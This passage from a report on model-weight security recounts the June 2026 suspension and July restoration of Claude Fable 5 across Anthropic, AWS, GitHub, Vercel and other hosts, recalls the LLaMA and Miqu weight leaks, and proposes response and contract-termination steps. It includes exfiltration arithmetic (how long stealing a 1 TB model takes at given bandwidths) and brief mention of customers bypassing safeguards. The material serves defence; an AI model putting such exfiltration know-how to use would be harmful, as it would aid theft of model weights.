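Anthropic seems to have announced the suspension before Willison lost access. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), a copy of the notice on Anthropic's status page, gives the time as 12:50 am on 13 June. That time is in UTC, according to tokenmixai's *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch*, which makes it 8:50 pm Eastern on 12 June. Willison's script was therefore still getting answers more than an hour after the notice. Perhaps Anthropic cut off customers in stages.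 A developer that needs proof of a shutdown should test the service rather than rely on the host's status page.

Revoking access on Amazon Bedrock required action by AWS. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces AWS's notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The notice is timestamped 1:26 am on 13 June, which is 9:26 pm Eastern on 12 June if the timestamp is in UTC. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* is dated 12 June, which is consistent with that conversion. The notice doesn't give the exact time Bedrock stopped answering requests.

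The suspension also affected companies that had no weights and only passed requests on. GitHub (2026) withdrew Fable 5 from its Copilot programming assistant on 12 June, leaving other Claude models available. Vercel runs a gateway, a service that lets programs reach models from many developers. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return.

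GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that people who chose Fable 5 in GitLab's programming tools got errors until engineers removed the model from the service. Netlify, another gateway company, reported failing requests at 4:25 am Eastern on 13 June. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, although Fable 5 stayed suspended for another 16 days. Netlify presumably meant that it had finished dealing with the errors.

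### The return in July

The US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said it would restore access through the cloud providers as quickly as possible.

In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, said Fable 5 would be back on Bedrock the next day. Engineers at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried it at 3:50 pm Japan time on 1 July (2:50 am Eastern). Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that requests worked through a route that used three American regions. A worldwide route returned errors, and Bedrock's newer Mantle service returned a message that the model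 did not exist.

Vercel also restored access on 1 July, as announced in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026). GitHub posted that Copilot had access again at 8:32 pm that day, without giving a time zone. It is less clear when access returned on the other two clouds. Microsoft had made Claude generally available in Foundry on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, according to *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (Virtualization Review, 2026). An undated post on Google Cloud's forum said that Fable 5 would return soon. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* says only that access through AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry followed "soon after" 1 July.

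| Service | Evidence of the shutdown (Eastern time) | Evidence of the return of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | First refusal at 9:59 pm, 12 June | 1 July |
| Claude.ai and Claude Code | Still working at 9:01 pm, 12 June | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | Notice at about 9:26 pm, 12 June | One route working by 2:50 am, 1 July |
| Google Cloud | Exact time unclear | Soon after 1 July |
| Microsoft Foundry | Exact time unclear | Soon after 1 July |
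| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | 1 July |
| Vercel's gateway | Exact time unclear | 1 July |
| Netlify's gateway | Requests failing by 4:25 am, 13 June | Unclear |
| GitLab Duo | Errors on 13 June, then removal | Unclear |

These events suggest that a developer can switch off a widely used model within hours, even on a Friday evening and when other companies are serving it. But every company involved cooperated, and would have faced legal trouble if it hadn't. A host that wanted to keep serving the model might not have complied.

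The suspension doesn't show whether AWS deleted the weights. The directive, as Anthropic described it, concerned access, and neither Anthropic's statement nor AWS's notice mentions erasing weights. AWS probably kept its copy throughout, since Bedrock was serving Fable 5 again so soon. But AWS could have deleted the weights and received them again, because copying a 1 TB model over a 10 Gbit/s connection takes only 13 minutes.

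Classmethod also found that Bedrock now listed the model in five regions, up from two on 10 June. One of the original two, in northern Europe, was no longer listed. A listing shows where customers can ask for a model, which may differ from where AWS stores it. Still, a developer in Anthropic's position should ask whether the host has made new copies and what happened to any copy in the region no longer listed.

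### Weights leaked by people who were allowed to have them

The best-known leaks of model weights came through people whom the developer had allowed to have them. Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it on to others.

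Meta sent removal requests to websites that carried the weights or tools for downloading them, but the requests could not remove copies on people's own computers. Within weeks, programmers had the smaller models running on laptops. Meta continued to approve researchers, and in July 2023 it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. By then, trying to recover the first version would have achieved little.

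In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of one of Mistral's unpublished models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. He said the leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark.

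Mensch did not say how the watermark worked or whether it had identified the customer. The watermark did not stop people from using the model. Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader credit Mistral, and others built new models from the leaked weights. A watermark works best for tracing a leak if each recipient gets a different mark that survives compression, because a leaker may well compress the file before posting it.

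Meta and Mistral had both given outsiders readable weights, so encrypted storage and limits on the developer's own network could not have prevented these leaks. A host that runs the weights only inside protected hardware has less opportunity to leak them.

The contractors who misused their access to Mythos Preview in 2026 also worked for Anthropic's partners, but they could use the model only through a service, so Anthropic could cut them off. Meta and Mistral could not stop strangers from using model files they had already downloaded.

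### How quickly to cut a host off

A sudden shutdown can seriously harm customers, because their software may stop working and a replacement model may behave differently or lack approval for their data. Developers and hosts normally give customers time to prepare. On 31 July 2026, GitHub announced that it would retire six models from Copilot on 1 September and named an alternative for each. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives June 2027 as the earliest planned date for removing the model from Bedrock, with at least six months' notice. In June 2026, however, Bedrock customers got at most a few hours' notice of a shutdown.

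CAs have long had to choose between fast revocation and keeping sites online. The CA/Browser Forum requires them to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, but acknowledges in its ballot that this doesn't consistently happen. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in one of its checks that affected about 3 million certificates. It revoked about 1.7 million by the deadline in early March and left most of the rest, because revoking them would have broken too many websites. That was reasonable because the bug, according to Cerenius and colleagues, did not affect users' security, but it would have been a bad choice if thieves had had the keys.

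With a model, the right first step depends on what has gone wrong. If customers have bypassed the safeguards, the developer should stop their requests or update the classifiers. If somebody may be copying the weights, turning customers away does little by itself, because the thief can still read the weights from running machines. The developer has to block the thief from sending the weights out, then shut down the running copies. It may be able to keep serving customers for a short time between those two steps.

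How short the wait before cutting off a host must be depends on the egress limit. At 10 Mbit/s, a thief can send out 10⁷ × 86,400 / 8 = 108 GB a day. If the thief needs all of a 1 TB model, waiting a day while customers move elsewhere gives away about 11% of it. If a compressed copy of 144 GB is enough, the same wait gives away three-quarters of it. At 10 Gbit/s, the full model can be sent out in about 13 minutes and the compressed copy in about 2, which leaves too little time for people to discuss what to do, so the approved response has to be automatic.

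An automatic response will sometimes shut down an innocent host. The developer can reduce the harm by having the automatic response only block unusual outgoing traffic and refuse new keys, while models that are already running continue to answer. Someone at the developer then decides within a fixed time, perhaps an hour, whether to shut those models down too. For a model that could help people make biological weapons, the developer might reasonably skip the delay and accept more mistaken shutdowns.

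Customers can choose a fallback in advance. The error message Willison received told him to use Opus 4.8, and Zheng explained how Vercel's customers could list other models for the gateway to try automatically. GitLab's users had to pick another model by hand. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check before switching whether their internal rules and promises to customers allow the replacement. A developer should also avoid a fallback at another host that might have the same security flaw.

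### Responding to a suspected leak

The developer and the host should agree on the steps below before the host gets the weights, and rehearse them. In a real emergency the first four may have to happen at almost the same time.

| Step | Who acts | Proof to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the evidence | Host and developer | Network, login and key-use logs, with a copy the host can't alter |
| 2. Block the way out | Host, with the developer watching | Time of the block, and traffic figures before and after |
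| 3. Refuse new keys and lease renewals | Developer | The key service's record of each refusal |
| 4. Warn other hosts that use the same chips or software | Developer | Time and content of each warning |
| 5. Move customers, then stop new requests | Whoever runs the service | Timed tests for every region, route and model name |
| 6. End the running copies | Host and the serving program | Signed final messages, checked against the list of machines |
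| 7. Work out what left | Outside investigators | Their report, and any watermark in a recovered copy |
| 8. Tell regulators, police and affected customers | Developer | Copies of the reports and the times they were sent |
| 9. Try to remove leaked copies | Developer's lawyers, courts and websites | Court orders, removal notices and a list of known copies |
| 10. Allow the host to resume, or end the contract | Developer | A signed decision, with evidence of the repair |

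Shutting down the running copies can destroy evidence, because erasing a machine's memory may also erase traces of the intruder. Investigators of ordinary break-ins often copy the memory first, but here that copy might contain the weights and could itself be stolen. The developer could leave one isolated machine running for the investigators, under joint guard, and shut down the rest.

The tests in step 5 should include indirect routes. Greenberg Traurig tells companies to look for other names for the same model, automatic fallbacks, and suppliers that might still be sending requests to it. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* describes a simple outside check that tried Anthropic's API and the gateway OpenRouter every five minutes during the June suspension. A developer could run a similar check on every host, though Classmethod's results show that a single host may need several tests.

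Traffic records can help with step 7. If the smallest useful copy of the model is 144 GB and the records show that at most 40 GB of unexplained data left the building, the thief can't have taken a complete copy over that network. The thief could still have stolen a disk or taken pieces from other hosts, so investigators also have to check the machines and add up the losses across hosts.

If the thief got only the encrypted weights, the developer should destroy that host's old data key and encrypt any replacement copy with a new one. If the thief may have both the weights and the key, a new key won't help, just as a new certificate didn't help website owners who kept their old key after Heartbleed. The developer then has to assume the stolen copy is permanent. It can still pursue the people who took it, warn anyone the model could be used to attack, and look for services selling access to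 it.

### Ending a contract on schedule

A routine ending gives everyone more time, and so more opportunity to collect proof:

| When | Who acts | What happens | Proof to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before | Developer and host | They tell customers the end date and suggest replacements | The dated notice |
| One month before | Host | It stops accepting new customers and lists every stored copy | A list signed by a named manager |
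| Last day | Whoever runs the service | It stops new requests | Timed outside tests |
| Last day | Developer | It refuses further keys and renewals, and removes the host from its public list | Key-service records and the log entry |
| Within one day | Serving program and host | They end every running copy | Signed final messages from the machines |
| Within 30 days | Host | It deletes stored copies and backups | A deletion record for each item on the list |
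| Within 30 days | Developer | It destroys that host's data key | The key service's destruction record |
| Within 90 days | Independent auditor | The auditor inspects a sample of machines and compares the records | The audit report |

These periods are suggestions, and a host with a few machines could finish much sooner. The one-day limit for running copies assumes a lease of 24 hours or less. Destroying the data key early is safer than waiting for the host to find every backup, but the developer must first check that no other host's copy depends on the same key.

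The contract should require the host to erase the weights but keep its logs of customers' use for a stated period before deleting them. The logs may be the only evidence of misuse that comes to light later, and a court may order the host to preserve them.

The manager who signs the list of copies should remain responsible for it after the contract ends. If a copy turns up a year later in a data centre that isn't on the list, the developer will need to know who confirmed that the list was complete.
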